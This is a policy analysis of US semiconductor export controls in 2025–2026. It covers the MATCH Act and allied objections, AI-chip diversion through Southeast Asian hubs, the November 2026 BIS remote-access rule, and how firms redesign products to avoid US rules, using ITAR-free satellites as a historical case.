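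The bill covers every DUV immersion machine, whatever its performance, while current Dutch rules require a licence only for some models. It also singles out Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory-chip makers YMTC and CXMT. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* explains that the bill would automatically include their affiliates, so a new subsidiary would be covered even before officials decided whether to list it.

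Pressure from allies and American technology companies changed some of the bill's text. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reports that the sponsors removed several restrictions, including a ban on equipment for etching at very low temperatures, but kept the countrywide ban on immersion machines. The Senate version also put more conditions on the fallback. According to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, Commerce would have to act once diplomacy was exhausted and further delay would materially harm US security.

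The bill's supporters argue that factory-by-factory controls are too easy to evade, because a company can buy machines for a plant that makes older chips and later move them to an advanced one. The bill therefore covers entire companies and, for some equipment, the entire country. Bill Huizenga, who chairs the House subcommittee on export controls, said in Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) that China was exploiting American and allied machines to modernise its military. In April, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on competition with China, urged the State Department to press the Dutch again, citing the halt to EUV exports as proof that pressure works. His letter, summarised in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026),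 responded to reports that ASML planned to ship more advanced lithography systems to China by the end of the year.

### Dutch, German and company objections

Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma wrote to the lower house of parliament that the cabinet opposes the MATCH Act's extraterritorial reach because each country should be responsible for its own export controls, according to a reader's comment on ChinaTalk summarising his letters. Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who told Politico that such measures were "unacceptable between partners". Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Sjoerdsma also told parliament on 26 November that the bill went "too far" because it covered technology that cannot make AI chips. He promised to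 try to keep it from taking effect even if Congress passed it.

Germany has objected too. German companies supply parts of ASML's machines, notably the optics, so they would lose orders if ASML did. The German and Dutch governments also regard Russia as the main threat to their security and worry less about China than Washington does. An American administration that seems accommodating towards Moscow therefore has a weaker claim on their help in Asia.

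The European Commission took up the Dutch case in the weeks before the vote. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that allies must agree on controls rather than impose them on each other, and told the American trade representative and commerce secretary the same. He also claimed that Europe's controls did not leak. Mediafax's *O lege americană privind exporturile către China provoacă tensiuni cu UE*, which draws on Reuters, reports that ministers agreed a common response would be important if the bill passed, without saying what it would be. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December.

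ASML has the most to lose. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of its sales are at risk. China provided 29.1 per cent of ASML's sales in 2025, and the company expected about 20 per cent in 2026. Roger Dassen, its finance chief, argues that a wider ban would speed up China's development of competing machines. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the trend partly supports him. The broker Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of China's equipment market has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Existing controls probably caused some of that increase, along with Chinese subsidies that began well before the controls. Chinese companies lag furthest in lithography, so a ban on lithography machines would hurt China more, and for longer, than a ban on etching tools.

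### The defence bill

The sponsors attached the MATCH Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. In July 2026 they got it into a package of amendments to the Senate version, according to a news item, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). By November it was in the Senate's text alongside the Chip Security Act, meant to stop smuggling, and the AI Overwatch Act, which gives Congress more say over chip exports. The Trump administration had offered technical comments on the MATCH Act without endorsing it, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026).

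Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, and he gave it on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as calling this "a significant endorsement". Eastland's Bloomberg report, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, says that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three measures with few changes. Under one change, toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines rather than face an outright ban. In early December 2026 Congress had not released or passed the final defence bill, so the act was likely but not certain to become law.

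### American reversals on AI chips

While Congress was asking allies to give up sales of machines, the administration was reopening China's access to American chips. Nvidia had designed the H20, a relatively weak AI processor, to comply with the limits on exports to China. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the chip there. In July it said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the much more powerful H200 for a 25 per cent share, and BIS began to consider applications case by case. By late 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped selling the H200 under these licences.

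Bart Groothuis, a Dutch lawmaker, complained that Washington wanted to block sales of European machines to China while letting American companies sell AI chips there. "It's not right, it doesn't make any sense," he said. A European government that gives up sales for a common aim needs to believe the United States will do the same. It is harder to persuade Dutch voters that repairing a ten-year-old machine is a shared security risk if a payment to the US Treasury can make a chip sale acceptable.

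It is less clear that the reversals changed any ally's decision. The Dutch were already reluctant to go as far as Washington in 2022 and 2023, when American policy was only getting stricter, and in 2026 ministers objected mainly to extraterritorial rules as such. The Netherlands also joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chip supply, months after the H200 decision, as Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance* reports. The reversals did give opponents of the MATCH Act a better argument, and probably made it politically harder to agree to. The AI Overwatch Act would remove part of that argument by barring sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, but would leave the H200 policy in place.

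### Whether coercion produced agreement

Speed is a large part of the case for acting first. BIS restricted exports of American equipment immediately in October 2022. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, adding an item to the shared list can take up to three years, and Russia, as a member, can veto it. If the United States had waited for consensus, China could have kept buying from every supplier.

Japan and the Netherlands kept their controls after 2023, and the Dutch extended theirs. Both countries now run them under their own laws, with their own officials. Allied companies also obeyed the American rules, which European companies had not been free to do in the pipeline dispute of 1982. An American rule may even help an ally's ministers, who can blame Washington when Beijing complains. If American toolmakers had continued to lose sales to foreign competitors, Congress might have had trouble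 sustaining the American controls at all.

The record can also be read as evidence that persuasion worked. The Dutch blocked the export of the EUV machine, although American law did not cover it, after private talks and seeing the intelligence. The Americans applied pressure in those talks, but they also gave the Dutch a specific reason to worry about one machine and one customer. Demands for broader controls have met more resistance, as they did in COCOM, because most DUV machines in China make chips with no military importance.

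A public deadline would also give Chinese companies notice and at least five months to buy whatever the new rules will cover. In the first round of controls, nine to eleven months was enough for imports to surge. Officials could reduce the risk by asking allies for temporary limits during the talks. Before officials extend the deadline, the House text requires them to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

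Amuse on X objects to the deadline from the opposite side. It supports pressure on the Dutch but says Trump should choose when to apply it and what to accept in return. Under current law, the president must seek allied controls consistent with American ones "to the extent possible". The MATCH Act would require equivalence, so the president could no longer accept a partial Dutch offer, such as tighter licensing without an end to repairs. Supporters would answer that this freedom produced the reversals on the H20 and H200, and that allies are more likely to move if they know the president cannot trade the demand away.

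The threat behind the deadline is also limited by American dependence on ASML. The United States could fine the company or cut it off from American parts and software, but Intel, and the TSMC factories that make Nvidia's processors, depend on its machines and on the engineers who maintain them. ChinaTalk expects the administration to enforce the act no further than it has to. If the Dutch government told ASML to keep servicing Chinese customers, Washington would have to choose between ignoring the breach and damaging the company its own chip industry needs most.

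## Diversion through third countries, from Dubai to Southeast Asia

Agreements among suppliers cover the first sale. The goods may then pass through distributors, freight companies and data centres in countries that make neither centrifuges nor advanced chips and did not help write the rules. Officials there decide whether to open a crate or check that a declared buyer exists. If they lack the power or the will to do so, the country that issued the export licence has to rely largely on the buyer's assurances.

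Buyers can choose their route, so the weakest hub matters more than the average one. Suppose customs officers in two hubs stop 80 per cent of illegal shipments and those in a third stop 10 per cent. A buyer who knows this sends everything through the third and loses a tenth of it. If the first two hubs raise their rate to 95 per cent, the buyer still loses only a tenth. The third hub's government may see little reason to tighten its checks, because the trade brings jobs and tax revenue, and any resulting weapon would probably threaten some other country.

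### The Khan network's hubs

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had equipped Pakistan's centrifuge programme through European suppliers, later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. His associates met Iranian officials in Dubai in 1987 and offered them centrifuge drawings and parts. Libya became his network's largest customer and ordered about 10,000 centrifuges.

B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman based in Dubai, arranged much of the Libyan order. In 2001 he brought part of it to Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a subsidiary of a Malaysian oil services group. A Malaysian police report published in February 2004 valued the contract at 13 million ringgit, then about $3.4 million. SCOPE made 14 kinds of component at a workshop near Kuala Lumpur and sent them to a Dubai trading company in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. SCOPE said it had believed the parts were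 for the oil and gas industry.

American and British intelligence agencies followed the last shipment. In October 2003 the German owner of the *BBC China*, which was carrying the parts from Dubai to Libya, agreed to divert the ship to Taranto in southern Italy, where officials removed five containers. Libya was already negotiating secretly with Washington and London, and in December it announced that it would give up its weapons programmes. Its records and equipment helped investigators identify the other suppliers. But the officials in Taranto had missed a container of centrifuge parts from Turkey, which reached Libya on the ship the following March.

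Malaysian police concluded that SCOPE had broken no Malaysian law. Malaysia had no general law on exports of dual-use goods, and neither did the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where companies could also move goods through free zones with little customs inspection. Neither country belonged to the NSG. Both belonged to the NPT, but that treaty binds governments and leaves them to control their own traders.

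Malaysia detained Tahir in May 2004 under a security law that allowed imprisonment without trial, and released him in 2008. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and the president pardoned him. Prosecutors had more success in countries with older export laws, but they were slow. A German court sentenced an engineer who had worked for the network to five and a half years in prison in 2008, five years after the seizure.

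### Resolution 1540

In September 2003, shortly before the seizure, President Bush had asked the UN Security Council to require every country to outlaw this kind of trade. The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution bound all UN members, including those that had never joined a supplier group.

The resolution concerns "non-state actors", meaning people and organisations that do not act under a government's lawful authority. Governments must not help them obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them, and must make it a crime for them to try. Governments must also protect sensitive materials and police their borders. The part that addresses the Khan case requires "appropriate effective" controls on exports, transit, transshipment and re-export, with checks on end users and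 penalties for violations. This made countries responsible for controlling goods that only passed through their ports.

The Council did not define "appropriate effective" or supply a list of goods. A committee collects national reports and matches countries that need help with those that offer it, but it has no inspectors and cannot punish a government for a weak law. More than 180 countries have filed at least one report. The reports describe existing laws but are poor evidence of whether customs officers enforce them.

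Several governments, including India, then outside the Council, and Pakistan, then a member, objected that fifteen countries should not write laws for the rest of the world. Pakistan voted for the resolution after receiving assurances about its scope. Developing countries make a similar complaint against the NSG, but the resolution gave every government the same duty. The Council later renewed the committee's mandate until 2032.

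### What the Emirati and Malaysian laws changed

The UAE passed its export control law in August 2007, more than three years after the resolution. In February 2007, BIS had proposed stricter licensing of US goods for a new category of "destinations of diversion concern". The UAE was an obvious candidate, though BIS never created the category. The timing suggests that the threat of stricter licensing contributed to the law at least as much as the UN obligation did.

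Emirati authorities reportedly closed 40 companies in the law's first weeks, but they did not set up the committee that administers it until 2009. The UAE had promised only to keep goods out of weapons programmes of the kind covered by Resolution 1540, not to enforce another government's embargo. Its chip exports to Russia later rose from $1.6 million in 2021 to $24.3 million in 2022, according to customs data compiled by the Free Russia Foundation. Many of those shipments may have been legal in the UAE, which had not joined Western sanctions.

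Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act in April 2010, just before its prime minister attended a nuclear security summit in Washington. The act covers exports, transit, transshipment and brokering, so an order like SCOPE's would now need a permit. It also has a catch-all provision for unlisted goods, which the trade ministry used in July 2025 to require permits to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country.

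Malaysian law therefore had the provisions it lacked in 2003, but officials had little information about where the chips went after they arrived. In late November 2026 the trade ministry still had no details from data centre operators about their customers based in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Operators had never been required to disclose this information, and most had signed confidentiality agreements. A company that rents out only the building and the power may not know who uses the machines inside.

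### AI chips through Singapore and Malaysia

Advanced AI chips are much easier to move than centrifuge parts because they are finished commercial products that thousands of companies have ordinary reasons to buy. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell them to China, but until November 2026 a buyer in Singapore or Malaysia could usually get them without one.

Court records from 2025 and 2026 describe how some of these chips allegedly travelled onward. The table shows each case as it stood when the authorities announced it, and charges are not findings of guilt.

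| Where and when announced | Goods and value | Places named | Position when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, February 2025 | Servers worth about $390 million | Singapore, Malaysia | Three men charged with fraud |
| California, August 2025 | Nvidia chips worth tens of millions of dollars | Singapore, Malaysia | Two people charged |
| Florida, November 2025 | 400 A100 chips exported, and later shipments of newer chips stopped | Malaysia, Thailand | Four people indicted |
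| Texas, December 2025 | At least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, exported or nearly so | China, Hong Kong | One man and his company had pleaded guilty, two more people charged |
| New York, March 2026 | Servers worth about $2.5 billion, with at least $510 million allegedly sent on to China | Southeast Asia | Three people linked to the server maker Supermicro indicted |

The Singapore case shows how a hub can act against diversion without enforcing American law. Prosecutors accused the men of lying to suppliers about who would use the servers, which is fraud under Singapore's own law whether or not Singapore endorses the American embargo. But prosecutors must prove that somebody made a false statement, and the supplier that received it may be abroad.

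Singapore has met that difficulty in investigating Megaspeed, a local cloud computing company with data centres in Malaysia. Megaspeed's purchases from Nvidia exceeded $4.8 billion in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), but the company denies sending any of the chips on to China. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital development minister, said the authorities began investigating the company in February 2025 and learned only around June that BIS was also interested in it. She said they then asked for help tracing servers and received very little from Supermicro, an American company, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. Singapore's home affairs ministry said the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help despite repeated requests, according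 to The Straits Times' *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*.

Teo acknowledged that law enforcement agencies often have reasons for withholding information, and the FBI may have been protecting its own case. Still, Washington was criticising the hubs for weak enforcement while one of them was trying to enforce its law and waiting for American evidence. BIS added Megaspeed and its Thai company to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, according to *美國收緊AI晶片管制* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

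### How many chips

No one knows exactly how many chips have been smuggled into China. In a 2025 report published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024, with a median of 140,000. They relied on partial evidence, such as reported deals, and had to assume how much trade had gone unnoticed. Their range is so wide that the estimate is much better evidence of substantial smuggling than of any particular number.

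In July 2025 the *Financial Times* concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people in the trade that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that April. The newspaper put the price of a rack of eight B200 chips at about $489,000. If spent entirely on such racks, $1 billion would buy roughly 16,000 chips, or about 65,000 a year at the same pace. That falls within Grunewald and Fist's range, although the two figures cover different years and the newspaper's is a minimum.

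Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for about 18 per cent of its sales in the year to January 2025, but delivered less than 2 per cent of its products there. The difference does not measure smuggling, because many international companies place orders through Singapore offices for delivery elsewhere.

BIS has few investigators. In the mid-2020s it had fewer than 200 special agents for all its cases, and a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. Its budget for 2025 was about $191 million, while the servers in the New York indictment were worth about 13 times as much. An officer who visits a data centre also needs the host government's permission, and can confirm only that the chips are there that day.

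Counts of smuggled chips leave out a largely legal channel. Chinese companies could rent time on chips in foreign data centres and use them over the internet, so no chips had to cross China's border. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, forecast in October 2026 that Southeast Asia would hold about 75 per cent of China's overseas AI computing by the end of the year, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*. In an interview in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk, a specialist on US-China technology policy, pointed to a White House statement that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had been trained on servers in Thailand.

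### The country tiers of January 2025

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which tried to address diversion worldwide by dividing countries into three groups. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes these groups in detail.

| Group | Treatment |
|---|---|
| A small set of close allies | Almost no restrictions |
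| Most other countries | Up to about 1,700 H100 chips, or the equivalent, per company each year without a licence, and a national cap of 50,000 for 2025–27 |
| Arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia | Existing bans |

A government in the middle group could double its national cap by signing an agreement with the United States. Large cloud companies could exceed the caps if they met security and reporting standards, but could place no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country and 25 per cent in the group as a whole.

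Caps of this kind address the weakest-hub problem because a smuggler who moves to a new country meets the same limits there. But a buyer could exploit the allowance for small orders by setting up several companies and ordering up to the limit through each. Carnegie proposed cutting that limit to around 300 chips. The rule also angered governments that Washington regarded as friends. It put India, Israel, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland in the middle group, with no stated way of moving up.

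In May 2025, the month the Trump administration dropped the rule, Carnegie warned that controls aimed only at the current smuggling centres would shift the trade, "perhaps to India, elsewhere in Asia, or Latin America". BIS had already restricted sales to the Gulf and Central Asia in 2023, and smuggling had since appeared in Southeast Asia.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS issued the replacement 18 months later, days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid reports about his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Fedasiuk thinks the affair made officials much readier to act. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) replaces the tiers with two main controls, one on destinations and one on the use of data centres.

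The first requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS will judge applications case by case. According to National Law Review, the criteria include the effectiveness of the country's export controls and its cooperation with BIS on enforcement. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports each month what it shipped and to whom.

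Holland & Knight adds the UAE to the list, except for transactions that involve only certain pre-approved entities. Unlike the other five, the UAE had faced US restrictions on its chip purchases since 2023 and had bargained for access. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to G42, an Emirati company, subject to security and reporting conditions.

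The second control applies to data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to their foreign subsidiaries. BIS measures this in "total processing performance" (TPP):

**TPP of a chip = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers it processes**

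An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold of 12 million TPP therefore corresponds to about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of 750. Newer chips have a higher TPP, so fewer are needed to reach the threshold. BIS counts linked data centres together, so operators cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work between them.

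If a data centre begins to serve Chinese companies above the threshold after its chips arrive, its operator must obtain a licence, even if nobody needed one at delivery. Centres that were already doing so had 90 days from 19 November 2026 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempted systems used only to recommend products or content, such as those that online shops run.

Exporters must find out whom a data centre serves and who owns those customers. According to Holland & Knight, if the centre will not tell them, BIS presumes that the exporters know about the prohibited use. This moves the investigation from an American official to a private supplier, which at least has a commercial relationship with the operator. The investigation still depends on what the operator chooses to disclose, and the operator may know only the name of an intermediary.

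BIS's authority over remote computing is less settled than its authority over shipments. Fedasiuk says the Commerce Department considered controlling remote computing in the mid-2000s, but its lawyers decided that it lacked the power. BIS has formally attached the new control to the export or transfer of the chips, which may help it in court. It also claims that an older restriction already covered data centres whose main remote user was a Chinese company, so some past deployments may have been illegal. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier projects contestable.

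BIS also warned the governments of hubs that it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under US export rules. The threat is broader than the one BIS made in 2007, when it proposed only stricter licensing.

### How the governments responded

None of the governments named said it would defy the rule. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" in an interview reported in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. His government had pledged to tell data centre operators not to host or serve companies that Washington had blacklisted. It also planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects once the United States officially communicated its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip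 restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). A bill requiring operators to disclose their chip imports was due in parliament in 2027.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit on this cooperation on 1 December, telling parliament that Malaysia accepted American conditions on American companies but would not stop Chinese or other foreign firms from investing there and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He described the American condition as a requirement that chips made in Malaysia by US companies go only to the United States. The November rule's summary covers chips entering Malaysia and mentions no such requirement, so he may have been referring to a separate demand in trade talks. Imposing a complex rule on other governments at three days' notice causes this kind of confusion.

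Singapore asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses. According to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*, its ministries said in a joint statement that they did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to evade other countries' laws, including export controls. This wording let Singapore support enforcement to protect its own reputation without accepting that American law applied there. CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reports that within two days of the announcement, Singapore and the United States had agreed to follow up on arrangements for continued access.

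聯合新聞網's *美嚴管先進AI晶片出口* reports that Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, said shortly before the announcement that American policy was unlikely to affect the country. Two weeks later his vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said data centre projects without American approval might be unable to finish construction, and promised to act against any centre that re-exported chips. At an industry conference in Bangkok, a manager from a Chinese company said potential customers had suspended projects, while the local head of Telehouse, a Japanese-owned operator, expected no direct effect.

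Brazil's government said it was assessing the impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). BIS justified the rule for all five countries by citing concern that restricted equipment was being diverted, Último Segundo's *EUA passam a exigir licença para venda de chips avançados ao Brasil* (2026) reports. In *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026), The Brazilian Report objects that this doesn't explain why Brazil belongs with four Asian hubs, and suspects the real reason is a TikTok-linked data centre under construction at the port of Pecém. If so, Washington acted on Brazil because of what a Chinese-owned company might do there, which is harder for a government to answer than evidence of a past shipment.

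China condemned the rule and said it would take necessary measures to protect its interests, according to The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions*. The dispute puts the hubs in a difficult position because many of their data centres depend on both American chips and Chinese customers.

### Who pays for enforcement

Resolution 1540 and the November rule both try to make hubs police goods they did not make, but they distribute the work differently.

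| | Resolution 1540 | The November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The Security Council, unanimously | One US agency, under White House direction |
| Who must act | Every UN member | Exporters and data centres, with pressure on their governments |
| Goods | Those related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | Advanced AI chips |
| What happens if a hub does little | The committee can ask questions and offer help | Buyers there may lose access to chips |
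| Who pays | Each government, with some foreign aid | Mostly companies and the economies of the hubs |

Under the resolution, a government has to draft a law, staff a licensing office and train customs officers to recognise unusual goods. This is expensive for a poor country with little sensitive trade, and the benefit is distant. The Council therefore invited richer members to help, and the United States has paid for training and equipment through a long-running programme on export controls and border security. However, donors can fund equipment more easily than they can persuade a government to prosecute a local company.

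The November rule puts much of the immediate burden on companies. Exporters must keep records on their customers' customers, and data centres must check who owns the firms that rent their machines. By late November Nvidia had reportedly stopped deliveries to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply, although BIS had not banned those deliveries. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 could be 0.19 percentage points lower in its worst case, in which data centres are disrupted for six months and a quarter of construction is postponed.

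The rules also burden companies unevenly. An American cloud company in Johor files monthly reports, while a Malaysian competitor there needs a licence for the same chips. BIS can defend the distinction by arguing that it can punish an American parent company more easily. But the distinction also gives American firms a commercial advantage, and governments that lose investment as a result may doubt that security was the only motive.

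The licence requirement also gives hubs a reason to enforce controls, which the UN duty never did. BIS will weigh each country's controls when it considers applications, so a government that investigates diversion may help its companies get chips sooner. This incentive works only if BIS can tell good enforcement from bad and answers applications promptly. As of late November, it had not issued clear guidance on how cloud providers should apply, although the 90-day period had begun. Singapore's experience with Megaspeed also suggests that a government may start an inquiry early, ask Washington for help and still end up on the list.

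The United States could not have obtained an equivalent duty on AI chips from the Security Council. Resolution 1540 passed because all five permanent members wanted to keep weapons from smugglers and terrorists. The chip controls are aimed at China, which is a permanent member and could veto such a resolution. They also cover goods that most governments regard as ordinary commerce, so a hub that enforces them takes a side in a way that Malaysia did not when it began requiring permits to export centrifuge parts.

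## Removing US content to escape US control

A company can sell to China without a US licence if it changes its product so that US rules no longer apply. It might replace an American part with a European one, or order its chips from a factory that has no American machines. Exporters call this designing out, and it is generally legal.

### When redesign pays

Redesign makes sense when it costs less than the company expects to lose by staying under US control:

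**redesign cost < number of sales × (chance of refusal × profit per sale + chance of delay × cost of delay)**

In an example with invented numbers, a European company expects to sell ten machines to China for €50 million each, at a profit of €8 million per machine. It thinks Washington would refuse 30 per cent of the licences and approve the rest late, with each delay costing the company €1 million. The expected loss is 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 1 = €3.1 million per machine, or €31 million in all.

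How much the company has to change depends on the rule. Each machine contains €15 million worth of controlled US parts, or 30 per cent of its price.

| US rule | What the company must replace | Cost of redesign | Worth it to avoid a €31 million loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% content threshold | €2.5 million of US parts per machine | €5 million | Yes |
| Zero threshold | All €15 million of controlled US parts | €60 million | No |
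| Rule based on production tools | Every chip from a factory that uses essential US equipment, as well as the US parts | €500 million | No |

Under the 25 per cent threshold, the company can replace only the US parts that are easiest to substitute and keep buying the other €12.5 million worth from American suppliers. This small change removes the whole machine from US control. Under a rule based on production tools, a partial redesign does not have this effect, because a single covered chip keeps the machine under US jurisdiction, and the machine's maker cannot re-equip another company's chip factory.

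Redesign is mostly a one-off cost, however, while the loss grows with every sale. At a loss of €3.1 million per machine, replacing all the US parts for €60 million would pay for itself by the twentieth machine. A government that expects refusals for decades can justify spending far more.

### Satellites without American parts

For most of the period since 1976, the United States has controlled commercial satellites as weapons under the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). In 1996 it moved them to the Commerce Department's more lenient dual-use list. Two American manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, had helped investigate why Chinese rockets carrying their satellites had failed, because an insurance broker wanted an explanation before it would cover more launches. The companies' licences did not cover data about the rockets, and members of Congress feared that the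 advice would improve Chinese missiles. Congress therefore passed a law in 1998 that returned satellites to ITAR the following year, although *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) points out that the violations mainly concerned the rockets.

ITAR had no content threshold. One controlled part of any value put a foreign satellite under US jurisdiction, and the State Department would not approve its transfer to China, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Thales Builds ITAR Free Satellite for China Avoiding ITAR Components*. Refusal was therefore almost certain unless the manufacturer removed every controlled part.

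The French company Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite in 2002. A Chinese rocket launched the first one in April 2005. Over the following years, China's Long March rockets carried about half a dozen ITAR-free satellites and electronics payloads, according to SpaceNews.

Other customers left American manufacturers because of delays, even when they had no plans to launch from China. An American company needed government approval to discuss technical details with a foreign buyer or insurer. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), based on a survey of 202 companies and business units, found that the State Department refused less than 1 per cent of licence applications between 2003 and 2006. But the average wait for a technical assistance agreement, which covers such discussions, rose from 52 to 106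 days. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* reports that Arabsat, a satellite operator owned by Arab states, gave two orders to the European company Astrium in 2003 instead of to its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared such delays.

Some American companies said in the survey that the European Space Agency had paid to develop parts to compete with theirs. Rick Fleeter, an American satellite executive quoted in Satellite Today's *ITAR* (2008), thought that foreign companies would never have developed their own radios and star trackers, which determine a satellite's orientation, if the United States had been a more open supplier.

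The ITAR-free label turned out to be wrong. The State Department had doubted it for years, but when it investigated the W3C satellite, Thales invoked a French blocking law, according to Export Law Blog's *U.S. Threatens Thales Alenia Space over "ITAR-Free" Satellite*. In 2013 Aeroflex, an electronics company in New York State, settled charges of 158 export violations for an $8 million fine, half of it suspended. SpaceNews reports that between 2001 and 2003 Aeroflex had sent France 100 circuits customised for the Spacebus 4000, the satellite model that Thales sold as ITAR-free. Aeroflex had relied on Commerce Department guidance to classify the circuits as dual-use goods, but only the State Department could decide whether ITAR covered them.

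Thales had long accused the US government of adding ordinary parts to the munitions list to block the company's Chinese sales. In August 2013, after ending the product line, it instead blamed American suppliers for misdescribing their products. A manufacturer that removes US content depends on its suppliers to classify thousands of parts correctly, and a mistake can surface years after the satellite reaches orbit.

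Congress had loosened the rules by then. The defence act for fiscal year 2013 let the president move some satellites back to the Commerce Department's list but kept the ban on exports to China, according to *Space Export Controls Update* (2014). The State Department (2014) revised its munitions list in May 2014, and commercial satellites moved to the Commerce list that November. European manufacturers could then use many American parts more freely in satellites for other customers, but they still could not use any in satellites for China, so they kept their original reason for building ITAR-free satellites.

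### What the fall from 63 to 41 per cent measures

*Hard Then, Harder Now* says that restrictions of this kind cut American companies' share of the world satellite market from 63 per cent to 41 per cent between 1998 and 2005. Its source is the Air Force Research Laboratory's assessment, which uses revenue figures from the Satellite Industry Association, a trade body. But in the assessment these percentages are averages for 1996–98 and 2002–05, and including 2006 raises the second to 42 per cent. The assessment also gives two other measures of the American share.

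| Measure | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from making satellites | 63% (1996–98) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 79% | 65% |
| The same, in geostationary orbit only | 72% (1994–98) | 66% | 62% |

The last row counts only geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Earth and are large and expensive. Leaving out satellites in other orbits nearly halves the fall, from 19 points to 10. Those satellites include the ones built for the Iridium and Globalstar telephone networks of the late 1990s, which flew in lower orbits. American companies had built most of them, and orders of that size did not return for years.

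Industry representatives quoted steeper declines. Marion Blakey of the Aerospace Industries Association told Congress that the American share of the export market had dropped from about 70 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005, according to SatNews (2009). The Satellite Industry Association claimed that the American share of the market for communications satellites fell by 30 points in 2000 alone, to 45 per cent. That year American manufacturers won 13 orders and European ones 16, according to Flight International. With only 29 orders in total, each accounted for more than three percentage points, so a few large customers could change the share substantially.

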